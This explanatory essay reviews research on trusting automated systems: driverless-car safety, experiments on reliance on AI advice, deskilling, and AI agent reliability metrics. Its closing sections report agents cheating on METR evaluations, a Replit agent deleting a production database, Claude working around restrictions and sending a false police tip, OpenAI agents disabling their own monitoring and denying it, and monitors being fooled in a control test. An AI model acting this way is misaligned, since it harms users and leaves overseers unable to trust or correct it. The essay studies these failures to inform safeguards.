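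Releasing software to a few cars first limits the damage mainly from faults that show up often. Suppose a new version causes one death every 10 million miles, about nine times the human rate. If a whole fleet that drives 4 million miles a week had the new version, it would cause a death about every two and a half weeks. If only 5% of the cars had it, there would be a 92% chance of no deaths in the first month. Engineers would have to catch the problem from more common signs, such as hard braking or driving past a stopped school bus.

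Waymo's crash figures combine all its software versions, which gives enough miles for a comparison with human drivers. But a fault in the latest version would hardly change a crash rate calculated over 271 million miles. The record is good evidence of how the company's cars have driven so far. Anyone who relies on it to judge next month's cars is also relying on the company's process for testing each release.

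### How safe is safe enough?

Some people would allow driverless cars on the road as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers, because they think waiting would lead to more deaths. Kalra and David Groves made this case at RAND in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They modelled many possible futures and found that releasing the cars early usually saved more lives than waiting for much better ones. Waymo cites RAND's modelling to defend its expansion.

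A simplified example shows that the argument depends on how early use affects later progress. Suppose driverless cars could take over a tenth of US driving, in which about 3,660 people a year now die. Cars available now that are 10% safer than human drivers would save 366 lives a year, and cars available in five years that are 80% safer would save about 2,930 a year. Introducing the first cars now instead of waiting for the better ones would save 1,830 lives over the five years, provided the better ones still arrived on time. But if a terrible crash turned the public against the technology and delayed the better cars, each year of delay would lead to about 2,560 more deaths, so a delay of nine months would cancel the whole benefit. If early use instead helped engineers improve the cars faster, the benefit would be larger.

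The strongest practical objection to a low safety standard is that nobody could tell when a car had met it. Waymo drove roughly 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would take nearly 30 years to reach the 6 billion miles needed to show that a car causes 20% fewer deaths than human drivers. A regulator who wants evidence on deaths sooner will in effect be requiring cars to be much safer than people. Injury crashes are hundreds of times more common than fatal ones, so they can reveal small improvements much earlier, but only if they are a good guide to deaths.

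It also matters which human drivers the cars replace. One reader of *Humans are very reliable agents* argued that a driverless car should have to match a rested, attentive driver, because the average includes drunk and exhausted ones. Another replied that the average is the right standard if machines replace everybody, but that the first people they replace will be taxi drivers, who are probably sober. Cheaper taxis might also persuade drunk people not to drive.

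Suppose 5% of miles are driven by impaired people who are ten times as dangerous as everyone else. If a sober driver has a risk of 1, the average risk is 0.95 + 0.5 = 1.45. A car that is 20% safer than average has a risk of 1.16, so a sober driver would be worse off switching to it. A car that is 82% safer has a risk of 0.26, and nearly everyone would gain. When the margin is wide, it matters much less which human drivers the car is compared with. Waymo has such a margin for injury crashes on city streets.

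### Do people judge machines too harshly?

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people which levels of traffic risk they would accept. Driverless cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars to be equally tolerable. An 82% reduction in injury crashes makes Waymo's cars about 5.6 times as safe on that measure, so they would meet that standard if people applied the same ratio to injuries.

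Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found that people want driverless cars to be very safe partly because they consider themselves better-than-average drivers. People also seem to lose confidence in a machine more easily than in a person. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen a statistical model make forecasting mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it do better than a human forecaster.

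People sometimes judge machines less harshly than humans. Awad and colleagues (2020) gave people descriptions of crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control of a car. When both had made a mistake, people blamed the human more. This could lead people to blame manufacturers too little, as when early accounts of the 737 MAX crashes focused on the pilots.

It is reasonable to judge machines somewhat more harshly than people. When a Waymo passed a stopped school bus in September 2025, the company had reason to suspect 3,000 other cars of the same fault. A taxi driver who did the same would give her employer little reason to suspect other drivers. One machine's error is therefore better evidence of future errors than one person's, at least until engineers have found the cause and shown that their correction works.

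But the suspicion should be limited to the function that failed. A passenger has good reason to avoid freeways in a Waymo for now. If she also refuses a Waymo for a trip across San Francisco and rides with an average human driver instead, she will be several times more likely to be in a crash that injures someone.

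## Experiments on AI advice: do people follow it when they should?

Someone who asks an AI system for advice can accept one answer and reject the next, whereas a passenger in a driverless car relies on it for the whole trip. Researchers have run many experiments on these choices about advice, and participants have often been poor at telling right advice from wrong. Explaining the advice tends to make people more willing to follow it but not much better at judging it.

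### How the experiments work

In the standard experiment, a person answers a question, sees an AI system's answer, and then gives a final answer. Her first answer shows what she would have done alone. If she gave only a final answer and it matched the AI's, researchers couldn't tell whether the AI had influenced her.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, based two measures on this design:

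- Switching to right advice: of the times when the person was wrong and the AI was right, the share in which she changed to the AI's answer. The technical name is relative AI reliance.
- Resisting wrong advice: of the times when the person was right and the AI was wrong, the share in which she kept her own answer. The technical name is relative self-reliance.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Each of them is right on 70 before seeing any advice, and the AI is right on 90. Each agrees with the AI on 70 questions, and 65 of those shared answers are right. On the other 30, the AI is right 25 times and the person 5 times. Ann adopts the AI's answer whenever they disagree. Ben adopts it four times in five, more or less at random. Carla thinks about each case and is fairly good at spotting mistakes.

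| | Ann | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice | 25 of 25 (100%) | 20 of 25 (80%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Resists wrong advice | 0 of 5 (0%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Final answers that match the AI's | 100 | 94 | 91 |
| Final answers that are right | 90 | 86 | 89 |

Ben and Carla both end up agreeing with the AI on more than 90 questions, but only Carla can tell good advice from bad. Ben accepts right and wrong advice equally often, 80% of the time. Agreement with an accurate AI is therefore poor evidence of judgement. A better test is whether someone switches to the AI's answer more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

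Ann shows no judgement, yet she gets the most answers right. Carla gains four answers by rejecting wrong advice but loses five by rejecting correct advice. When the AI is this accurate, even someone who judges its advice well can do worse than someone who accepts all of it.

### Do explanations help?

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was a simple text classifier that was right about 86% of the time overall, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right only half the time. They did not tell participants how accurate it was. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the verdict.

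| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 30% | 39% |
| Resisted wrong advice | 72% | 69% |
| Final answers that were right | 54% | 56% |

The explanations helped people accept correct advice, though the result was only just statistically significant. They made no clear difference to how often people resisted incorrect advice.

In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people who saw only the AI's verdict switched to its answer 30% of the time when they should have and 28% of the time when they shouldn't have. They barely distinguished right advice from wrong, although the paper concludes that they were good at recognising wrong advice because they resisted 72% of it. With explanations, the figures were 39% and 31%, which suggests a little judgement.

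Other experiments suggest that explanations work mainly by persuading people. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by two to four percentage points. But participants overrode wrong advice 38% of the time with explanations and 40% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples made people more likely to switch to correct advice than explanations that only pointed out important features. But explanations with examples also made people less likely to resist wrong advice than no explanation did. Explanations with this effect are useful if the AI is usually right but harmful if it is usually wrong.

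### Three definitions and an alternative

Researchers disagree about what appropriate reliance is. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments, most published between 2023 and 2025, and found three definitions. Ten studies took a traditional view and measured only whether people ended up accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Another ten used Schemmer's measures, which Raees and Papangelis call the appropriateness view. Two took a dominance view and measured whether the AI's influence was good or bad for people's decisions.

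The table below applies all three to Ben's 100 answers.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Times | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 65 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 20 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
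| Right | Wrong | Right | 1 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

On the traditional view, Ben relies appropriately 86 times, which is the number of questions he gets right. He also overrelies nine times, although in five of those cases he had made the same mistake before he saw the advice. Schemmer's measures exclude the 70 questions on which he and the AI already agreed. On the dominance view, a switch from a wrong answer to a right one is "beneficial overreliance", which is a confusing name for what is correct on the other two views. Two studies that both report overreliance may therefore have measured different things.

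The review found mixed results for attempts to improve reliance, with seven studies reporting improvements, five reporting worse reliance and six finding no clear effect. Making people think before accepting advice helped, and so did giving them a second opinion. Highlighting important features, showing similar examples and displaying the AI's uncertainty did not help. The negative results seem less discouraging because they came partly from hard tasks and AI systems that made a poor first impression, neither of which is a proposed way to improve reliance.

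Most of the studies also used questionnaires, which are a weak guide to behaviour here too. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's own reports of how much they relied on the AI explained only 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, take a different approach. They define a person's reliance as the share of disagreements in which she follows the AI, and compare her score with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. A person can lose points by following the AI too often or too rarely, which they call reliance loss. She can also lose points by following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss:

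total loss = (best possible score − best score at her rate of following) + (best score at her rate of following − her actual score)

An ideal decision-maker who recognised all five pieces of wrong advice in the example would follow the AI in 25 of the 30 disagreements and get 95 answers right. Ben follows it in 24, and the best possible score at that rate is 94. He scores 86. Of the nine points he loses, one comes from following the AI slightly too rarely and eight come from following it in the wrong cases. Telling him to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would hardly help, because he needs a way to recognise its mistakes. Ann loses five points, all from following the AI too often.

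Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's explanations had not improved people's scores, and Bansal's team suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI slightly too often, but this lowered their scores very little. Nearly all of their lost accuracy came from following the AI in the wrong cases.

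The weak point of this method is its estimate of the ideal decision-maker's score. Guo and colleagues mostly estimated it from the experiment's own data, in effect with hindsight, so the score is higher than anyone could achieve and exaggerates discrimination loss. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate, so the finding probably holds, but the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

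### Nurses with good and bad predictions

Experiments with hotel reviews are a poor guide to how people use AI advice in a hospital. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, ran a more realistic test with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten patients' vital signs and laboratory results and rated, from 0 to 10, their concern that the patient would soon need emergency care. The AI's predictions ranged from good to poor. Participants worked without AI, with the AI's prediction as a percentage, with AI notes on the relevant data, or with both.

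Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%. When the predictions were most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%, which is possible only if scores can be negative. A score could be negative if, for example, it measured how much more concerned participants were about emergency patients than about stable ones, and the AI's mistakes made them more concerned about the stable patients.

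The notes made little difference, even when they did not support the prediction beside them. Rayo, one of the researchers, said the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, outweighed everything else.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often the AI could be badly wrong and still help. If an accurate prediction improves performance by 55%, a badly wrong one reduces it by 100%, and every prediction is one or the other, the AI helps on average as long as fewer than about 35% of its predictions are badly wrong. A hospital system would presumably be badly wrong much less often. But one patient's benefit can't be transferred to another, and somewhat better judgements about ten patients may not make up for ignoring one who is about to collapse.

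The experiment had too few licensed nurses to show whether experience protects people, as it partly protected Dratsch's radiologists. Morey and colleagues want hospitals to test staff and AI together, including on cases where the AI does badly, before using a system on patients. This seems sensible because neither the AI's accuracy nor the nurses' accuracy alone would have revealed the problem.

### When someone takes the AI away

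The experiments so far measure whether people accept right answers, but accepting them can also do harm if people stop practising. In Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, people worked through a series of problems, some with access to GPT-5 and some alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip a problem without penalty.

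| Task | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved by those who never had AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by those who never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The original fractions experiment exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues left out people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. When the researchers repeated the experiment, they screened everyone before the AI was available, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. They also screened people beforehand in the reading experiment, where the gap was 13 points.

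Measures of appropriate reliance do not capture harm to a person's skills. In the fractions experiments, the researchers had given GPT-5 the correct solutions, so a participant who copied all of them would have a perfect score for switching to right advice and no wrong advice to resist. She could still finish less able to do fractions than someone who had struggled with the problems alone.

How people used the AI seemed to affect how well they did later. In the repeated fractions experiment, 61% of those with AI said they mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who mainly asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had similar pretest scores, but people chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

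Each session lasted about a quarter of an hour and the test came immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the effect on people's arithmetic lasted until the next day, let alone permanently. Participants' pay did not depend on right answers, and some may have been annoyed at losing a tool that had been doing the arithmetic for them. The effect also differs from the possible loss of skill among endoscopists, who had decades of experience before they used AI, whereas Liu's participants may mainly have missed some practice.

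In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) studied 124 people who could ask an AI for help with logic puzzles. Each request revealed one correct piece of the solution and deducted points. Everyone took a test without AI before and after this phase, and all groups improved. The group that lost the fewest points per request improved least, but the evidence for a difference was weak. For people who had used the AI, scores with it overestimated how well they would do alone. An employer who judges staff only by their work with AI could likewise overestimate how well they would do during an outage.

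### A design that limits the harm

Making the AI refuse to give complete answers is one way to protect people's skills, but it can frustrate weaker learners, and others find ways around it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) left the answers available and instead told people how they were using the AI. In the experiment, 704 people practised fractions and then took a test without help. Most practised with an assistant that gave hints by default and complete answers only on request.

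After each problem, some participants read a short message that described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding. The message did not tell them to use the AI less. Other participants earned fewer points for a right answer if they had asked for more help, though the points were not worth any money.

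People who received the messages asked for complete answers on about 12% of problems and later solved about 66% of the test problems. The other people with AI asked for complete answers on 16% and solved 60%. People who practised without AI solved 65%, so the messages seem to have prevented harm from using AI without raising scores above what people would have achieved without it. The evidence is thin, because the 95% interval for the messages' effect on test scores includes a small decrease. The points had no clear effect on either outcome.

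The group with AI but neither messages nor reduced points scored only three percentage points lower on the test than the group without AI, which could easily be due to chance. Maier and colleagues contrast this with Liu's results and suggest that fewer of their participants wanted complete answers because they had to ask for them. Another possible reason is that Maier's participants knew a test without AI was coming, while Liu's did not. The two studies may not disagree, though, because Maier's result is too uncertain to rule out a six-point loss, the gap in Liu's repeated experiment.

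### How well the findings apply to current AI

Most people in these experiments had little personal stake in the tasks they used AI for. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI. Schemmer's participants earned an extra 12 cents for each right answer. Someone deciding whether to have an operation will probably think harder about advice than someone sorting hotel reviews for a small payment. But effort alone does not give people the knowledge to spot a mistake, so higher stakes may not make them much better at judging advice.

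Most of the AI systems were also far weaker than those of late 2026, which makes the results hard to apply. A classifier that is right half the time gives people many chances to accept or resist wrong advice. If an AI is instead wrong on 1% of questions, and people would have answered 70% of those correctly on their own, a participant would have a chance to resist wrong advice about once in 143 questions. In a session of 16 questions like Schemmer's, only about one participant in nine would have such a chance.

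Researchers can avoid this problem by adding errors, but people who see wrong advice every few minutes may behave differently from people who see it twice a year. The experiments are therefore least informative about the situation that is becoming most common, in which a user has seen hundreds of good answers and then receives a bad one. Automation bias would probably be stronger in that situation, but each user would also see far fewer errors, so total harm could still fall.

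Nearly all the measures also assume that advice is a single answer, either right or wrong, but an AI model may now write a ten-page report with two mistakes in it. A user who corrects one mistake and misses the other has both rejected and accepted wrong advice. Ibrahim and colleagues add that models tend to agree with their users, which makes a mistake that fits a user's existing opinion especially hard to notice.

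### When the user cannot judge the answer

Schemmer and colleagues say that when nobody can recognise the AI's errors, people should always follow it if it is more accurate than they are on average, and never follow it if it is less accurate. Ann's policy is then the best one available.

The value of a user's own opinion falls quickly as the AI improves. Suppose an AI is right on 99% of yes-or-no questions, a user is right on 70%, and their mistakes are independent. Of 10,000 questions, they would disagree on 3,040. The AI would be right on 2,970 of these (10,000 × 0.99 × 0.3) and the user on 70 (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.7), so the AI would be right in about 98% of their disagreements.

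If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the user should overrule the AI only if she has noticed something at least 42 times as likely to appear when the AI is wrong as when it is right (2,970 / 70 is about 42). A vague feeling that the answer is odd will seldom be strong enough evidence, but discovering that the answer relies on a nonexistent court case would be.

Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and found that the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by considering their opinions as well. People who had the AI's advice still did worse than the AI alone, because they sometimes overruled it.

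For a user who can't judge each answer, appropriate reliance has to mean choosing a good policy for which system to use for which tasks. She can't count the errors herself, so she needs evidence from someone who can check the answers. Patients already rely on surgeons this way. Few could say whether an operation was the right one, but they can find out whether the surgeon is qualified and how previous patients have fared.

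The party that is more accurate on average may still be worse in some cases, which is a good reason not to always follow it. In the nursing experiment, neither the participants nor the AI did better on every patient. A nurse who is less accurate than the AI overall may see that a patient has turned grey. Because the AI's data doesn't include this, she has good reason to overrule it. Her reason is much weaker if she is only interpreting the same data differently.

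Some answers are much easier to check than to produce. Someone who could never solve a hard sudoku can confirm in a minute that a completed grid is right. Similarly, a user can run a program on examples with known results or look up a citation, even if the AI is much better at writing them. The gap in ability between the user and the AI matters most for answers such as a diagnosis or a business plan, where the first clear sign of a mistake may be the harm it causes.

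Ibrahim and colleagues point out that other questions, such as whether to leave a job or a marriage, may have no agreed right answer. When there isn't one, nobody can measure how accurate the AI is, so the argument for always following the more accurate party doesn't apply. A person could still ask the AI what she has overlooked and then decide herself, which is closer to asking for a hint than for the answer.

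## AI agents: how often they fail and how much to delegate

People can ignore an AI's advice, but an AI agent acts before anyone has checked its work, so people have to decide in advance what to let it do. The agent's average success rate is a poor guide to that decision.

Suppose two agents each process 100 invoices and get 90 right. Agent A always fails on the ten invoices in foreign currencies, while agent B fails on a different ten each time. A firm that uses A can give the foreign invoices to a clerk, who needs five minutes for each, or 50 minutes in all. A firm that uses B needs the clerk to check all 100, which takes more than eight hours.

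The firm can reduce B's random errors by running it three times on every invoice and taking the majority result. This lowers the error rate from 10% to at most 2.8%, whereas A would make the same mistakes all three times. The vote helps only if the firm takes it before acting on any of the results, because two correct runs can't recover money that an earlier run sent to the wrong supplier.

Two agents with the same score can also do very different amounts of harm. If both mishandle one invoice in ten, an agent that leaves those invoices unpaid will annoy some suppliers, while one that sends the money to a stranger could bankrupt the firm.

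### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took these distinctions from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. They divide an agent's reliability into four parts and try to measure each separately from its accuracy. They use twelve metrics, including these four:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same outcome when it repeats a task. If it succeeds in a share *p* of its runs, it scores (2*p* − 1)². Five successes in five runs score 1, as do five failures, while four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04.
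- Robustness is whether small changes upset the agent. The researchers reword the instructions without changing their meaning, then divide the new success rate by the old one. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence shows when it has failed. The researchers pair every success with every failure and count how often the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing would score 0.5.
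- Safety is how rarely the agent breaks a rule and how little harm results. The score is 1 minus the share of tasks with a violation multiplied by the average severity, which runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a severe one.

An agent that caused catastrophic harm in one task in 100 would still have a safety score of 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate requirement.

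The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent acts for an airline's customer service and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. They ran each agent on every task five times, then tested it with reworded instructions, changed data formats and tools they had deliberately made fail. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was and used a language model to check whether it had broken any rules.

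Accuracy rose steadily over the 18 months of releases, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents handled broken tools well but were more sensitive to wording, the opposite of what one might expect. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has since added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two newer Gemini models. All four are clearly more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA. The tracker also corrects the original paper's consistency formula, which gave zero to any task without five identical outcomes, and closes loopholes that had let agents find GAIA's answers. It does not yet cover Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

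How reliability compares with accuracy depends partly on the scale. Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. But the agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.69 on reliability partly because it fails so consistently, so an agent can fail most tasks and still get a high score. Measured as the shortfall from 1, the most reliable agent's unreliability is 0.13, less than half the least reliable agent's 0.31.

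The most accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.54 for telling its successes from its failures, which is barely better than guessing, and no agent scores above 0.75. A firm therefore can't yet rely on an agent's confidence to decide when to let it work alone and when to call a person.

### What a time horizon measures

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the time people needed. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have time horizons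 of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the work would take a person, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The people METR timed knew little about each project beforehand, so an employee familiar with the work would be faster than they were.

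The chance of success also varies among tasks of that length. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many of its failures were therefore like agent A's. A user who knew which tasks it could do would get far better results than the 50% figure suggests.

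The horizon itself is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between individual people, would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. With an error of that size, the true figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

Cheating can make the figure meaningless. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs and broke task rules more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the model's horizon as 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR drops those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR regards none of these figures as robust. An employer faces the same difficulty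 when an agent reports that a job is done, because the agent may have cheated.

Agents do worse on work that is hard to score. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

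Company data also suggest a large gap. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data with an extrapolation of METR's trend. The extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times Naam's estimate for OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate for Google (about 9 minutes). Staff may give agents some tasks that nobody could complete, which would make the agents look worse than they are. Even so, a firm planning to delegate its own untidy work should expect results closer to OpenAI's than to METR's.

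### How much shorter a task has to be

Few people would delegate important work to an agent that fails half the time. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate how much shorter a task must be for an agent to succeed more often. He assumed that the risk of failure is the same for every minute of the task, measured in the time a person would need. The agent's success rate then falls with task length as a radioactive material decays, and its 50% horizon, *T*, is its half-life. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is:

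p = (1/2)^(t/T), so t = T × log₂(1/p)

With a 27-hour horizon, the agent should be able to complete tasks of about 8.7 hours with 80% reliability, 4.1 hours with 90% and 23 minutes with 99%.

Constant risk is an assumption that can be tested against METR's measured 80% horizons. The 50% and measured 80% figures below come from Metavert's copy of METR's data, and the predictions come from Ord's formula.

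| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 minutes | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 336 minutes | 186 minutes |

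All six models fall short of the prediction. The formula seems too optimistic, although the margins of error are wide and the results aren't independent, because the models did the same tasks. The measured 80% horizons are between a tenth and a quarter of the 50% horizons, whereas the formula predicts a third. At the measured ratios, the 27-hour model's 80% horizon would be between 2.6 and 6.3 hours instead of 8.7.

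Ord has since changed his mind and now thinks that an agent's risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes this newer view but points out that differences between tasks could produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks, on which it never fails, and 100 hard ones, on which it has a 50% risk of failing every hour. In the first hour, 50 of the 200 attempts fail, or 25%. In the second, 25 of the remaining 150 fail, or 17%. The overall risk falls because failed attempts at hard tasks drop out, even though neither kind of task becomes safer.

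Giving an agent smaller pieces of work won't make it reliable if there is a kind of task it can't do, because one of the pieces will still contain the part it can't do. Sorting tasks by kind would help more.

Even if the risk is constant, splitting a task doesn't by itself make the agent more likely to complete it. A 27-hour task contains about 69 pieces of 23 minutes. If the agent has a 99% chance of completing each, its chance of completing them all is 0.99⁶⁹, or 50%, the same as for the unsplit task. Splitting helps if someone checks each piece and has the agent redo the bad ones before it goes on. At five minutes each, the checks would take nearly six hours, much less than 27.

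The 99% figure is the least certain. METR does not publish one, because estimating it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Shortening a task from 23 minutes to five might therefore make it only slightly easier for AI.

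### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted an entire production database even though its instructions forbade such changes. Rabanser and colleagues argue that tests with their metrics could have revealed the weakness before release. They make this argument in hindsight, but companies now disclose enough similar cases to show that the deletion was not an isolated failure.

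*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that the company's model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one version sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The police site marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. The company called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

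OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. On 20 October it described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that the agents might merely have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) links to another OpenAI report, on a breach of the company's research infrastructure during a test on 19 July.

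These disclosures are evidence of how agents fail, but they don't show how often. They cover only the cases that someone noticed and the company chose to publish, and nobody outside the company knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. The failures differ from those of a worn valve or a broken sensor in several ways.

Unlike a worn valve, an AI agent may respond to a safeguard by trying one route after another until it finds a gap. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. The risk therefore depends on how hard the task is and what restrictions the agent meets, so a failure rate measured on easy tasks is a poor guide to the rate on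 hard ones.

Greater ability can also make the problem worse. A stronger valve is safer, but a more capable agent can get past more restrictions.

Backups are also less dependable for AI agents than for mechanical parts such as valves, because an agent may switch off a monitor that it can reach. In METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring, a researcher played a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR thinks current models would find this very hard because the monitors can read a model's written reasoning. They could not read the researcher's notes, and METR thinks they would have caught him almost immediately if they could.

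Finally, unlike a broken part, an agent may say that it followed the rules when it did not, so its own account of its work is weak evidence. Investigators need logs that the agent can't change.

### Limits that do not depend on a failure rate

An employer who doesn't know how often an AI agent will misbehave can still limit the damage when it does, much as a safety factor protects a bridge from loads nobody predicted.

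**Narrow permissions.** An agent that has access only to a copy of a database can't delete the original. Limiting access is a much stronger safeguard than telling the agent not to delete anything, as Replit's customer had done. In another case that Rabanser and colleagues describe, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator only to find cheap eggs, and it spent $31.43 on groceries. It should have asked him to confirm the purchase, but that safeguard worked only if the agent followed it. Without access to his payment details, it could not have bought anything.

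Permission requests interrupt the user. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and each takes 15 seconds, she spends 50 minutes a day approving them. She will probably start to approve them without reading, or give the agent access to everything at once. Giving it broad access to a few harmless systems may protect her better than having it ask constantly about every system.

An employer can make some of an AI agent's actions reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days and holding payments until the next morning. This takes extra storage and causes delays, and it helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. A 30-day holding period would be too short for an error that took two months to come to light, as the false police tip did. Once a customer has read an email or medical records have leaked, the action can't be undone.

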